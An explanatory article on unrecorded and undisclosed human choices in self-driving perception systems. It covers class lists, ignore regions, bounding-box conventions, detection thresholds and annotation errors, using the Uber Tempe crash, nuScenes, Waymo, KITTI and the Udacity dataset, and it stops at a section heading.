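# Undocumented labelling and design choices in machine perception systems

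## What a perception system is and which decisions go unrecorded

A self-driving car has to establish what is around it before it can choose how to move. Its perception system does this, using sensors and software that turns their raw data into a list of objects, positions and conditions, such as a cyclist 40 metres ahead on a wet road. In most perception systems, the main part of that software is a trained statistical model. Engineers train the model to recognise cyclists from examples rather than written rules. They collect recordings of streets, have people mark the cyclists in them, and adjust the model until its output resembles the marks.

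People decide what counts as a cyclist, where a cyclist's outline runs, what annotators may skip, and how a car responds to a cyclist once it has detected one. Companies and research groups publish some of these decisions. Many others never appear in public, and outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone recorded them.

Vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and vehicles with driver assistance both depend on perception systems. An ADS does the whole driving task without a human driver, within its operational design domain (a stated set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions). Driver assistance steers or brakes while a human driver must supervise. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Mary Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, points out that both rely on databases of labelled images.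 Cummings argues that automation has moved human error from the driver, at the end of the chain of events, to the coding at its start. Many of the decisions involved are made outside the code, so "coding" is a narrow term for them.

### One person with a bicycle

In 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's perception chain is unusually well documented because the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a long report. In a case like this, the chain from the person to the brakes has seven stages. Code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they enter the product, tends to miss decisions that people make at each stage.

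**Sensor data.** Cameras record light, radar times the return of radio waves, and lidar does the same with laser pulses. Uber's car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar. Before training a model, a company sends cars out to record data, and somebody chooses the cities, the hours and which recordings to keep. If hardly any of the recordings show a person walking a bicycle in the dark, the model has few examples of that situation to learn from. A reviewer may find no error in the code, because the fault is a gap in the data.

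A **label** is the answer attached to a piece of training data, such as a box marked "pedestrian". Annotators pick it from a class list, the fixed set of permitted categories, and follow annotation rules on what to mark, how to draw it and what to leave out. Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street images, has written rules. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) gives the class definitions that guided both labelling and quality control. Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists "person", "rider" and "bicycle" as separate classes, so someone had to decide which applies to a person walking a bicycle. It also states that labelled foreground objects must never have holes, so the road visible between the spokes of a wheel is labelled as part of the bicycle.

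Annotators also disagree, and a developer has to choose how to measure the disagreement and how much of it to tolerate. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, describe this as a matter of individual discretion in data science, with no generally accepted measure and no accepted cut-off for discarding annotations. Code reviewers don't see any of this, because the rules are in a manual for annotators and the labels are in data files.

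In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. Developers decide which classes to merge, how heavily to penalise mistakes on each class, and which parts of the data to turn into ignore regions, where the model is neither rewarded nor penalised. Some of these decisions appear in the code but are easy to overlook. Cityscapes supplies a table of labels as a Python file, in which every class has an ID number. An ID of −1 means that the class is left out of the reference images, and the file gives licence plates as an example. Another number replaces the ID when developers generate images for training. A reviewer can confirm that −1 is a legal value and that the program runs, but has no reason, from the number alone, to ask whether it is safe for a car to learn nothing about that class.

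**Detection.** The trained model runs on new sensor data and returns candidate objects, each with a class and a confidence score. The software discards any object that scores below a threshold set by developers. Suppose the person with the bicycle scores 0.4. The software keeps that detection if the threshold is 0.3 and discards it if the threshold is 0.5, but the lower threshold also makes the car react to more shadows and plastic bags. The threshold is usually one number in a settings file, and neither value is a programming error. Choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms the company will accept to avoid missing one person.

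Tracking software links detections from successive moments into a single object with a speed and a heading. Its designers choose how many detections it needs before it treats an object as real, and what happens to the object's history if the model first classifies it as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The tracking code and the detection code can each be sound on their own but work badly together, and reviewers who read one change at a time seldom see both.

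**Prediction.** The software next estimates where each object will go, based on an assumption about how objects of that class behave. Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". According to the NTSB, it generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could still project a crossing from the person's observed speed. An object classed as "other" also had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A reviewer can check that the program applies these assumptions correctly, but has to observe how people in Tempe use the streets to learn whether the assumptions are true there.

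**Planning and braking.** Planning software picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions of everything else, and the brakes carry out the plan. People decide how much room the car leaves around other objects and how hard it may brake. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, though the Tempe police calculated that the car could have averaged about 9 on that stretch of road. Such a cap looks like good engineering because it spares passengers and following traffic a violent stop when the system is mistaken, but it also keeps the car from braking as hard as it can when the object is real.

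Reviewers would catch more if they could check the code against a requirement, which is a written, checkable statement of what a system must do, such as detect a person pushing a bicycle at 60 metres, at night, in 999 of 1,000 trials. Requirements for perception are often missing, though the operational design domain can imply part of one. Uber confined its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather short of heavy rain and snow, but set no limits on lighting. Allowing the car to drive after dark implied that it had to detect people in the dark, whether or not anybody wrote down how reliably it had to do so.

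### Unnoticed, unwritten, undisclosed

Three different things can have happened when a decision is nowhere to be found.

Some decisions may go unrecorded because nobody noticed making them. A developer who downloads a detection program with a threshold preset at 0.5 and never changes it has chosen 0.5. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, observe that practitioners may often be unaware that they are making decisions as they build a model. Modellers also cannot record rejecting alternatives they do not know exist. Chen (2026), in *Assessing human decisions in tabular machine learning model creation*, asked 70 people who build models from tables of data how they handle missing values. Over half made risky assumptions, mainly because they knew little about the different reasons why values go missing.

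Sometimes people make a decision knowingly but don't record it. For example, a team might debate whether a cyclist and their bicycle should get one bounding box or two, settle on two, and tell the annotators on a call. When the people who know about the decision leave, that knowledge is lost.

Or a full record exists and the company keeps it private, as firms ordinarily do with annotation manuals and braking logic.

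The unnoticed default and the unwritten agreement are both unrecorded choices. A choice is undisclosed if it may well be on file inside a company, where outsiders cannot see it. The difference matters for remedies because a disclosure law can make a company release a private manual only if someone wrote one.

Public evidence seldom settles which of the three has occurred. In all three cases, an outsider might see a car brake late and find no mention of thresholds on the company's website. Even an official investigation may settle only part of the question. Uber explained to the NTSB why it had designed its emergency braking as it had, which shows that people made that choice deliberately but not that anyone had written down the reasons before the crash. In research, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that reference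 labels result from a series of choices that researchers often do not report. A reader of published papers can conclude only that such choices are unreported, since a laboratory's notebooks may contain what its papers omit. In the sections that follow, "unrecorded" therefore applies only where the makers' own account, or somebody with access to their files, shows that no record existed, and "undisclosed" applies to all other cases of this kind.

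### How far the choices change the result

A single one of these decisions can greatly change a model's measured accuracy, as an example from Högberg and colleagues shows. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, trained again, and got 92%. The second task was easier, so a reader who saw only the two accuracy figures would be wrong to conclude that the second model is better. That depends on whether someone choosing a landing site needs the distinctions that the merger removed.

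To expose such judgements, Cummings and Li built models on transport data and noted each point at which they had to use discretion, counting twelve in *Subjectivity in the Creation of Machine Learning Models* (2021). Their longer account of the work, *Machine Learning Tools for Informing Transportation Technology and Policy* (2019), lists eleven and gives the details.

Cummings and Li used their larger dataset, which held 914,890 crashes in California and Washington, to study which features of road design do most to make a crash serious. They made judgement calls about the data well before any modelling. They kept 16 of the 248 recorded features, dropped 53,481 records as unusable, and filled in missing values in 660,675 others with estimates drawn from similar crashes. Close to three quarters of the final records contain at least one estimated value.

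Cummings and Li then trained two types of model to predict whether a driver would be killed or badly hurt. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a single readable weight, and a neural network, which spreads each feature's influence over many internal connections. Only 2.62% of the crashes were that serious, so a model that always predicted "not serious" would be right 97.38% of the time but catch none of the serious crashes. Cummings and Li had to choose a cut-off above which a prediction would count as "serious", the same kind of choice as a detection threshold. For the regression they chose 0.0234, where overall accuracy and the share of serious crashes caught were about equal, at 72.63% and 71.14%. The network's accuracy was almost the same, at 71.84%.

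The choices of model and method mattered more for the question about roads. In the regression, 11 of the 16 features were statistically significant by the usual test, and 8 met a rule that a feature should at least double the odds. The network has no single weight for each feature, so Cummings and Li tried four common methods of ranking them, such as removing one feature at a time and measuring the change in accuracy. All five rankings, including the regression's, put vehicle type and the driver's sobriety near the top. Traffic volume ranked first in two, third in another and ninth in another, and was negligible in the remaining one. Three people then read the same table. A student engineer and a junior engineer concluded that the length of a uniform stretch of road was among the three most important features, while Cummings, the senior member, thought the models too inaccurate to support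 any conclusion beyond vehicle type and sobriety.

The rankings differed more on the smaller dataset, which covered 310 pedestrians struck by vehicles. The speed limit was the strongest predictor of death in the regression. It ranked third, sixth and twelfth in three of the four readings of the network and was negligible in the other. The pedestrian's age ranked second in the regression and in all four readings.

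This is good evidence, within limits, that defensible choices lead to different answers. The data are tables of crash records, with no images or sensor readings, and the models were mediocre. With only 26 deaths among the 310 pedestrians, the network's results shifted each time it was retrained. Some disagreement is expected because the ranking methods measure different things, and Cummings and Li say that the readings of the larger dataset are not radically different. The experiment also doesn't show that practitioners fail to record their choices, since Cummings and Li recorded theirs. But it suggests why a record matters. An analyst short of time would probably have produced only one of the five rankings, and whoever received it would have had no sign that the other four were possible.

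Choices also multiply. Simson and colleagues took the task of predicting which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and allowed just four decisions about the model:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which of nine racial and ethnic groups to keep in the training data | 511 |
| Whether to withhold race, sex, both or neither from the model | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| Simple or complex model | 2 |

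Combining these choices gives 16,352 different models. Four more decisions about evaluation allow 48 ways of scoring each model, for a total of 784,896 results. Simson and colleagues computed them all. Their fairness measures, which compare a model's errors between racial groups, ran from 0 to 1, the full possible range.

Nearly all of the 16,352 models come from the choice of groups, without which there would be 32. Much of the spread in fairness came from differences in scoring, and the results were far closer together under one fixed evaluation method. Simson and colleagues warn that when developers leave a group out of the evaluation as well as the training, they hide whatever the model gets wrong about that group. An ignore region that covers both training and scoring can likewise hide a perception system's errors on a class of road user.

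In the example of the person with the bicycle, two labelling rules, five confidence thresholds, three ways of treating an object whose class changes and two braking limits would likewise multiply to 60 possible configurations of the car. These choices also interact. A low threshold that lets through more doubtful detections helps little if the tracker discards an object's history whenever its class changes, so an engineer who tests each setting separately can approve all four and still not know how the car will behave.

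## Class lists and annotation rules

Annotation rules reach the car through the training loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels and that training makes smaller step by step. For a detector that gives an answer at many locations in an image or a lidar scan, the loss looks roughly like this:

L = Σᵢ mᵢ · ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over all locations i. At each location, pᵢ is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the label, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. The mask mᵢ is 1 at ordinary locations and 0 inside an ignore region.

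Suppose a pedestrian stands at one of these locations, and the half-trained model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. The next adjustment depends on what the annotators did:

| What the annotators did | Label | Mask | Penalty | Slope | Effect on the "pedestrian" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
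| Drew a box | pedestrian | 1 | 1.20 | −0.7 | Training raises it |
| Drew nothing | background | 1 | 0.36 | +0.3 | Training lowers it |
| Marked an ignore region | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The slope is the rate at which the penalty changes as the model's raw score for "pedestrian" rises, and training moves the score in the opposite direction to the slope. Inside an ignore region, both the penalty and the slope are zero. Annotators could put any label there and the same training run would produce exactly the same model, so the model learns nothing about what the mask covers. It will still give some answer when it encounters a similar object on the road, but that answer will come from what it learned elsewhere.

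Leaving a person unmarked is riskier than covering them with an ignore region. Without a box or an ignore region, the person is in effect labelled as empty road, and each pass through the data trains the model slightly more towards that answer. Someone looking at a picture of the finished labels may miss the difference, because the person has no pedestrian box in either case.

Developers can also mask the loss class by class. In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) adapted a detector using a few sample images per class, as part of an attempt to automate annotation from written guidelines. Each image had labels for only one class, so cars and trucks in the pictures of police officers had no boxes. They computed the loss only for each image's labelled class, because otherwise the police pictures would have trained the detector to reject cars and trucks.

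### Which classes exist

nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its annotators marked objects in 23 classes, but the official detection task has only 10. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the dataset's makers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Fourteen of the original classes went into the 10, and the other nine became "void". Among the void classes are wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility", which covers small vehicles such as kick scooters.

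The box counts in a third-party summary, *data card nuScenes*, make the selection look less mechanical than a threshold of 10,000 suggests:

| Original class | Boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
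| Personal mobility | 395 | None |

All of these classes except "adult" fall below the threshold. Police officers are rarer than strollers but stayed in because they were judged similar enough to other pedestrians. The same judgement was not made for people in wheelchairs, even though the full name of their class in the dataset is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair". The supplement does not explain the difference.

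There was good reason not to score wheelchairs as a separate class, because the 503 wheelchair boxes may show as few as 13 wheelchairs, and a score based on so few would be mostly noise. Annotators labelled two frames per second, so one object can appear in 40 frames of a scene. But this doesn't explain why the makers left wheelchairs out of the pedestrian class. Adding all three dropped classes would have increased the number of pedestrian boxes by less than 1%.

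The effect of a "void" label on a trained model depends on the code of the developer who trains it. MMDetection3D's *NuScenes Dataset*, a tutorial for a toolkit that developers use to train detectors, reserves the label −1 for objects to ignore. If a developer masks the void objects, the model gets no training on wheelchair users. If the developer just deletes their boxes, wheelchair users become background, and training lowers the pedestrian score wherever one appears. During scoring, a detector's correct report of a wheelchair user as a pedestrian also counts as a false alarm if the scorer has neither a box nor an ignore region at that spot.

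Merging classes loses information in a less noticeable way. A model trained on the 10 classes can't label anyone as a child, so downstream software can't treat children differently unless it estimates who is a child from the height of the bounding box.

Newer detectors look for whatever a user names in words, so they don't need a fixed class list in the same sense. Ma and colleagues used one of these, GroundingDINO, on 18 classes drawn from the nuScenes guidelines. They criticise earlier work for neglecting rare but safety-critical classes such as strollers and wheelchairs. Their 18 classes include strollers and personal mobility again, but still not wheelchairs.

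Ma and colleagues also found that the name of a class can greatly affect how well a detector finds it. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. After adaptation to the sample images, the detector scored 0.0 on a class called "personal-mobility" and 9.4 when they renamed it "personal-mobility, small kick scooter". With the reworded names, the average over all 18 classes rose from 16.6 to 18.2, but the score for construction workers fell from 28.4 to 25.7. The detector still scored only 3.5 on children, compared with 58.8 on adults. Some of that gap must exist because children are hard to tell from adults in a distant image, which no wording would fix.

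The Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, has several class lists. According to Waymo's *Perception* page, annotators drew 3D boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in the lidar data, and 2D boxes around the same things except signs in the camera images. They drew the camera boxes separately rather than projecting them from the lidar boxes. Parts of the data also have labels for every lidar point, in 23 classes, and for every pixel, in 28. The box class names alone don't show which class, if any, covers a person on an electric scooter. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a more recent driving dataset, has a separate class for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways.

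### Riders, bicycles and bicycle racks

Some datasets label a moving cyclist as one object, while others label the rider and the bicycle separately. Ma and colleagues point out that a "bicycle" box in nuScenes includes any rider, which is not how most people use the word. Waymo's box classes include "cyclist" but have no class for a bicycle alone, while its classes for lidar points include both "bicyclist" and "bicycle". Cityscapes, the street-image dataset from the previous section, also separates the rider from the bicycle.

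Drawing one box around a rider and bicycle lets the car treat them as a single object that moves together. However, "bicycle" may then mean either a cyclist in the traffic lane or a bicycle chained to a fence. nuScenes partly makes up for this with extra labels for an object's activity, but they help only if developers use them.

The choice is also hard to undo. A developer can merge separate boxes for rider and bicycle into one, but splitting a single box takes new annotation because the box doesn't show where the rider ends. If a developer trains one model on both kinds of data without converting them, the same prediction will count as correct on some images and wrong on others.

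nuScenes treats bicycles in racks in yet another way. Annotators didn't box them individually, and the official scoring ignores racks. When the makers trained PointPillars, a lidar detector that served as one of their baselines, they removed all lidar points inside the racks from the training data. This is a stronger step than a mask. With a mask, the model still receives the sensor readings and only the penalty disappears. Here the readings themselves were gone, so PointPillars trained on streets where a full bicycle rack looked like empty space. A car in traffic has nobody to remove those points for it. And since the scorer skips racks too, the benchmark result would be the same whether the detector handled them well or badly.

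Excluding objects from the score can change the result greatly. PointPillars had an average precision of about 1% on bicycles in nuScenes, but 30% when only the detections and labels on roads and sidewalks were counted. The nuScenes paper suggests that bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked, partly hidden and hard to see. Newer detectors do far better than PointPillars, but readers of any detector's bicycle score still need to know which bicycles were counted. The 30% score might be more useful for a car that only has to avoid moving cyclists, but it would be misleading for a delivery robot on a forecourt full of parked bicycles.

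### Where a box ends

When a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, an annotator can either box only the visible part or guess where the feet are and box the whole body. Waymo's rule for camera images is to box only the visible part.

The difference matters for any software that estimates distance from the size of a box. An object of real height H at distance Z appears in the image with a height in pixels of

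h = f · H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian who is 1.8 m tall and 20 m away appears 1,000 × 1.8 / 20 = 90 pixels tall. If the parked car hides the lower half and the rule is to box the visible part, the box is 45 pixels tall. To get a distance, the software turns the formula around to Z = f · H / h. If it assumes that the box shows a whole person, it gets 1,000 × 1.8 / 45 = 40 m, twice the true distance. At 15 metres per second, the car would reach the person in 1.3 seconds, while the estimate suggests 2.7.

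Software can instead estimate distance from the bottom of the box, assuming the feet touch the road there, but in this example the estimate is worse. With a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, the feet of a person 20 m away appear 75 pixels below the horizon. The visible box ends at the waist, only 30 pixels below the horizon, so the software calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 m.

The error also changes suddenly. As the person steps out from behind the parked car, the box grows from 45 to 90 pixels and the height-based distance estimate drops from 40 to 20 m, as though they had moved 20 m closer.

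A mismatch between conventions also lowers scores. Scorers usually compare two boxes by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian is 90 pixels tall, a box around the upper half of the body shares 45 of the 90 rows in a whole-body box of the same width, so the overlap is 0.5. Ma and colleagues required an overlap of 0.5, a common threshold, in their tests on camera images. A detector that had learned the visible-part rule perfectly would only just meet that threshold against the whole-body box, and if its box were one pixel shorter, the scorer would count the pedestrian as missed.

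Most engineers would not call either rule wrong, whether it has annotators box the whole body or only the visible part. Whole-body boxes suit distance estimates, but annotators have to guess at what they can't see.

Problems arise when the annotation rules use one convention and the developers of the distance code assumed the other. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so cars with them depend less on the box.

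3D boxes also contain guesses. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025), a retrospective by people who made the dataset, describes how annotators boxed vehicles too distant for the lidar. They took the sideways position and size from the camera and the distance from the radar. They often couldn't see the vehicle's length, so they filled in a typical length for that type of vehicle. A model trained on these boxes learns those typical lengths too.

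Annotation rules need to define where a car's edges are, even when the whole car is visible. *Annotation Instructions*, from the annotation company Kognic, gives the example of a rule that 3D boxes should exclude side mirrors. Mirrors can add more than 10 centimetres on each side, which matters when a self-driving car has to pass another car on a narrow street. Programmers can make the planning software allow for the mirrors if they know that the boxes exclude them.

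### Small, distant and unlabelled objects

Every dataset needs a point where an object is too small or too faint to count. KITTI, an influential driving dataset from 2012, sorts objects into easy, medium and hard by the height of the box, how much of the object is hidden, and how much of it lies outside the image. Its "DontCare" label marks areas where annotators left objects unlabelled, for example because they were too far from the laser scanner. The scorer doesn't count detections in those areas as false alarms. Developers who want to mask the same areas in training have to set this up themselves.

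Fong and colleagues complain that most researchers who use KITTI report results only for cars of medium difficulty and so ignore much of the dataset. For nuScenes, they chose a single main score that averages over all ten classes, which stops researchers from picking the easiest one. The score still leaves out the classes that became void.

A minimum box height also sets a maximum distance, which is shorter for shorter people. With the same camera as before, a hypothetical rule that excludes boxes under 25 pixels high would exclude a 1.8 m adult beyond 72 m and a 1.2 m child beyond 48 m, even if nobody intended to treat children differently. If annotators box only visible parts, the rule would exclude a half-hidden adult beyond 36 m.

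Rules for lidar data usually count points instead of pixels. Fong and colleagues discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams spread over about 41 degrees and takes a reading every 0.32 degrees as it turns. If the beams are evenly spaced, readings at 50 m are about 1.2 m apart vertically and 28 cm apart horizontally, so a person 1.8 m tall and 0.6 m wide returns about three points. At 100 m the average is below one, so many people at that distance have no lidar points, and their boxes are kept only if they contain a radar point.

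A person may still be visible in a camera image after their box has been removed. Unless the developer masks that area, a camera model trained on these labels learns to treat the person as background. Fong and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the other direction, where camera-only models lose points for missing labelled objects that show up in lidar or radar but not in any camera image.

Developers then add filters of their own. When the nuScenes makers trained their lidar baseline, they used a box as a positive example only if it held at least one lidar point. For one of their camera baselines, they dropped objects that were less than 40% visible or more than 50 m away. The two models therefore learned from different subsets of the same labelled objects.

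Waymo's dataset grades the difficulty of objects mainly by their number of lidar points. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the dataset, has two levels modelled on KITTI's, and *LiDARFormer* (2023) gives the criteria. An object with more than five points is level 1 unless annotators marked it as hard. An object that has one to five points, or is marked as hard, is level 2. An object with no points belongs to neither level. The levels depend on the sensor as well as the scene, because a denser lidar could move the same person at the same distance from level 2 to level 1.

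Waymo also defines ignore regions by location, which it calls "No Label Zones". A typical one is the opposite side of a highway. Skipping these areas saves annotators a great deal of work, and cars behind a median barrier seldom matter. Each lidar point has a flag that shows whether it lies in a zone, and Waymo's scoring code requires researchers to report which of their detections overlap one. In training, researchers have to apply the flag themselves. If they forget, the model learns to treat unlabelled cars across the highway as background, even though they look just like the labelled cars on the near side.

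### Who can read the rules

Companies that pay for annotation usually have written rules. Kognic keeps them inside each customer's project, where project managers, developers and administrators can create and view them, but the rules are not public.

Public datasets are only somewhat more open. Among the main lidar detection datasets, Ma and colleagues found official annotation guidelines only for nuScenes and PandaSet. For the others, they found only instructions to help users with the datasets' competitions. Mixed Signals has since published the instructions given to its annotators.

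nuScenes is among the best documented of these datasets. In the main paper, *nuScenes* (2020), the makers list the class definitions and annotator instructions among the things they publish. But a contractor did much of the deciding. Scale AI, the company that labelled the data, says that it chose the classes, wrote the instructions and managed the quality checks. Fong and colleagues call those checks "undocumented" and add that annotation firms typically don't reveal how they check their work. Scale AI may well have a full internal record, so the checks count as undisclosed here. Still, it is telling that the people who commissioned the dataset could not describe them.

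Research in other fields has similar gaps. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited*, drew a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across the biomedical, physical and social sciences. In 45 of them, researchers had apparently made new labels by hand. Geiger and colleagues checked what readers could learn about the work:

| Question | Papers with no information, out of 45 |
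|---|---|
| Who were the labellers? | 19 |
| What instructions did they have? | 22 |
| How did they train for the task? | 38 |
| Did several people label the same item? | 31 |

Of the other 23 papers, 21 described instructions with definitions or examples. The remaining two gave enough detail to show that the labellers had only the question itself, and they are the only cases in which the study shows that no instructions existed. For the 22 papers that did not mention instructions, the researchers may have had a long manual or none.

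The sample is small, and its papers weren't about driving. The readers also found the papers hard to judge. On the question about instructions, they all agreed at first for only 47.5% of the papers and settled the rest by discussion. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much they disclosed about labelling, conference papers averaged 0.31 and journal articles 0.53. This result may carry over to perception research, which relies heavily on conferences.

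### Whether annotators follow the rules, and whether the rules decide the result

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that annotators apply it. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) compares labelling with answering surveys, a field in which researchers have studied such problems for decades. Survey respondents often skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept. An annotator who is sure what a bicycle is has little reason to check whether the box should include the rider.

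Examples can also mislead annotators. When a survey question lists only common examples, respondents leave out uncommon items more often than they would with no examples. Similarly, a guideline that illustrates "pedestrian" with walking adults could make annotators more likely to overlook someone crouching beside a car. The layout of the labelling screen matters too. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labellers gave two labels for each item, and models trained on those labels performed better when the two questions were on separate screens.

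Most of this evidence comes from surveys and text labelling, and Eckman and colleagues present much of it as hypotheses for others to test. Drawing a box around a truck leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether a post is hateful. Still, the experiment with the screens shows that a detail of the form that hardly anyone would think to record can affect the finished model.

The effect of differences between annotation rules is less clear when a detector moves from one dataset to another. Ma and colleagues trained the lidar detector CenterPoint on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with 30 classes, after converting its class names to those of nuScenes. The detector's average precision on nuScenes was 3.6, compared with 25.4 for their own method, which learns from a few labelled images and no 3D boxes.

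Ma and colleagues blame the lidars. The Argoverse 2 cars carry two 32-beam units and collect about twice as many points per second, with a different range and field of view. This is plausible because a detector trained on dense point patterns may not recognise sparse ones. But the rules about riders, hidden objects and minimum point counts can still differ when the class names match, and Ma and colleagues didn't test the effects of the sensor and the rules separately.

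The nuScenes dataset covers two countries with the same sensors and annotation rules. Three baseline detectors scored only 1 to 8% lower, in relative terms, on the Singapore scenes in the validation set, which was kept out of training, than on the whole validation set. This is only weak evidence that the country alone matters little, because the detectors were trained on scenes from both countries. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need to annotate the same recordings under two sets of rules and train the same detector on each set of annotations.

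## Errors, gaps and automatic labels in driving data

Annotators don't always follow the annotation rules. If the rules say to box only the visible part of a person, a half-height box around someone behind a parked car is correct, but leaving out the box for a pedestrian in plain view is an error. Both affect what the model learns, but an auditor who checks the labels against the rules will flag only the missing box.

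It can be hard to tell from the labels alone whether a box is an error or follows a labelling rule. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, found similar faults in KITTI and nuScenes and sorted them into four kinds: missing boxes, boxes around nothing, badly fitting boxes, and boxes that show an object's full size instead of its visible part. A full-size box is an error only if the rule is to box the visible part. In the dataset they studied most closely, the makers had converted 3D boxes into 2D ones. 3D boxes usually enclose the whole vehicle, so many of the full-size boxes probably came from the conversion rather than from careless annotators.

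### Random and consistent errors

Suppose annotators boxed a share q of the pedestrians who look a certain way and left the others as background. If the model gives all these pedestrians a probability p, the average penalty under the logarithmic loss from the previous section is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so with enough data the model's score for such pedestrians tends towards the share of them that annotators boxed.

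Suppose two annotation teams label the same 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom are crouching, and each team misses 50 people, an error rate of 5%. The first team misses people at random, so about 95% of every kind of pedestrian has a box and the model's score settles near 0.95 for all of them. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the car still detects everyone. The second team misses exactly the 50 who are crouching, so the model's score goes to about 1 for upright people and about 0 for crouching people, and the car can't detect someone crouching to change a tyre.

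Random errors only partly average out. A model that would give a pedestrian in fog a score of 0.52 with perfect labels gives about 0.49 if annotators miss 5% of such pedestrians, which is below the threshold. A large model trained on little data can also memorise individual wrong labels. Random errors of a few pixels in the position of a box mostly cancel, but if annotators all draw boxes 3 pixels too wide, the model will too. Adding 3 pixels to both the width and height of a box 15 pixels square makes its area 44% larger.

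Systematic labelling errors occur in industry. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts and sorted the problems they described into 18 types under completeness, accuracy and consistency. One expert had seen annotators systematically mislabel red cars. Another had used a class list from the US that had no trams, so even annotators who followed it perfectly would produce no tram labels for the model to learn from. Experts who reviewed the list considered systematic mislabelling among the most damaging errors, because models learn the wrong pattern from it.

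Saeeda and colleagues counted how often each problem came up in the interviews, so the list doesn't show how common each error is in the data. Several of the 18 types, such as vague guidelines and missing feedback, are causes of wrong labels rather than wrong labels themselves.

### How many labels are wrong

The best-known bad dataset in this field came from Udacity, a company that runs online courses. In February 2020, Brad Dwyer, the founder of the computer vision company Roboflow, published the results of checking the dataset's 15,000 street images by hand. According to Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists*, he found problems in 4,986 images (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no bounding boxes. There were no labels at all in 217 images, although they showed vehicles, street lights or people. Some boxes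 surrounded nothing, duplicated other boxes or were far too large. VentureBeat reported that Autti, the firm that labelled the images, had used a mixture of machine learning and human workers.

Udacity replied that it had made the dataset years earlier purely for education, when such data were hard to find, and had never said the labels were complete. The project had been inactive for three years, and Udacity's own car ran only on a closed test track. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the dataset endangered anyone on the road. Dwyer didn't think bad data had contributed to the Tempe crash. But thousands of students had used the dataset to learn how to build a self-driving car.

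The 33% figure is a poor guide to labels in general. It is the share of images with at least one problem, so the share of wrong boxes could be much lower. Dwyer also called the dataset particularly poor compared with others from fields such as medicine.

Professional labels have errors too. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a program called Fixy to find objects that annotators had missed. It works in four steps:

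1. A trained detector runs over a recording that annotators have already labelled.
2. Fixy links overlapping detections from one frame to the next, so that each object has a track.
3. It sets aside every track that contains a human label. Each remaining track is either an object that the annotators missed or a false alarm by the detector.
4. It compares the size and speed of each remaining object with those in existing labels, and puts the most plausible ones at the top of a list for a human auditor.

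A box of about 45 cubic metres that moves steadily at 2 metres per second is probably a truck. If the box changes size and jumps around between frames, it is probably a false alarm.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which a leading labelling firm had annotated. They found missing labels in 32 of the 46 scenes they checked. In those scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32 to 39% for checks that programmers had written by hand. They also searched all of one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data and found 24 missing objects, 18 of which Fixy had caught. The scene seems to have already failed an audit, so 24 may be unusually high. Fixy also found a motorcycle that the organisation's auditors had missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles.

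Fixy is good at finding where labels depart from the labelling rules but poor at finding flaws in the rules themselves, because its detector learned from labels made under those rules. If the rules leave out wheelchairs, the detector will seldom propose one for Fixy to list.

### What correction changes, and how test labels mislead

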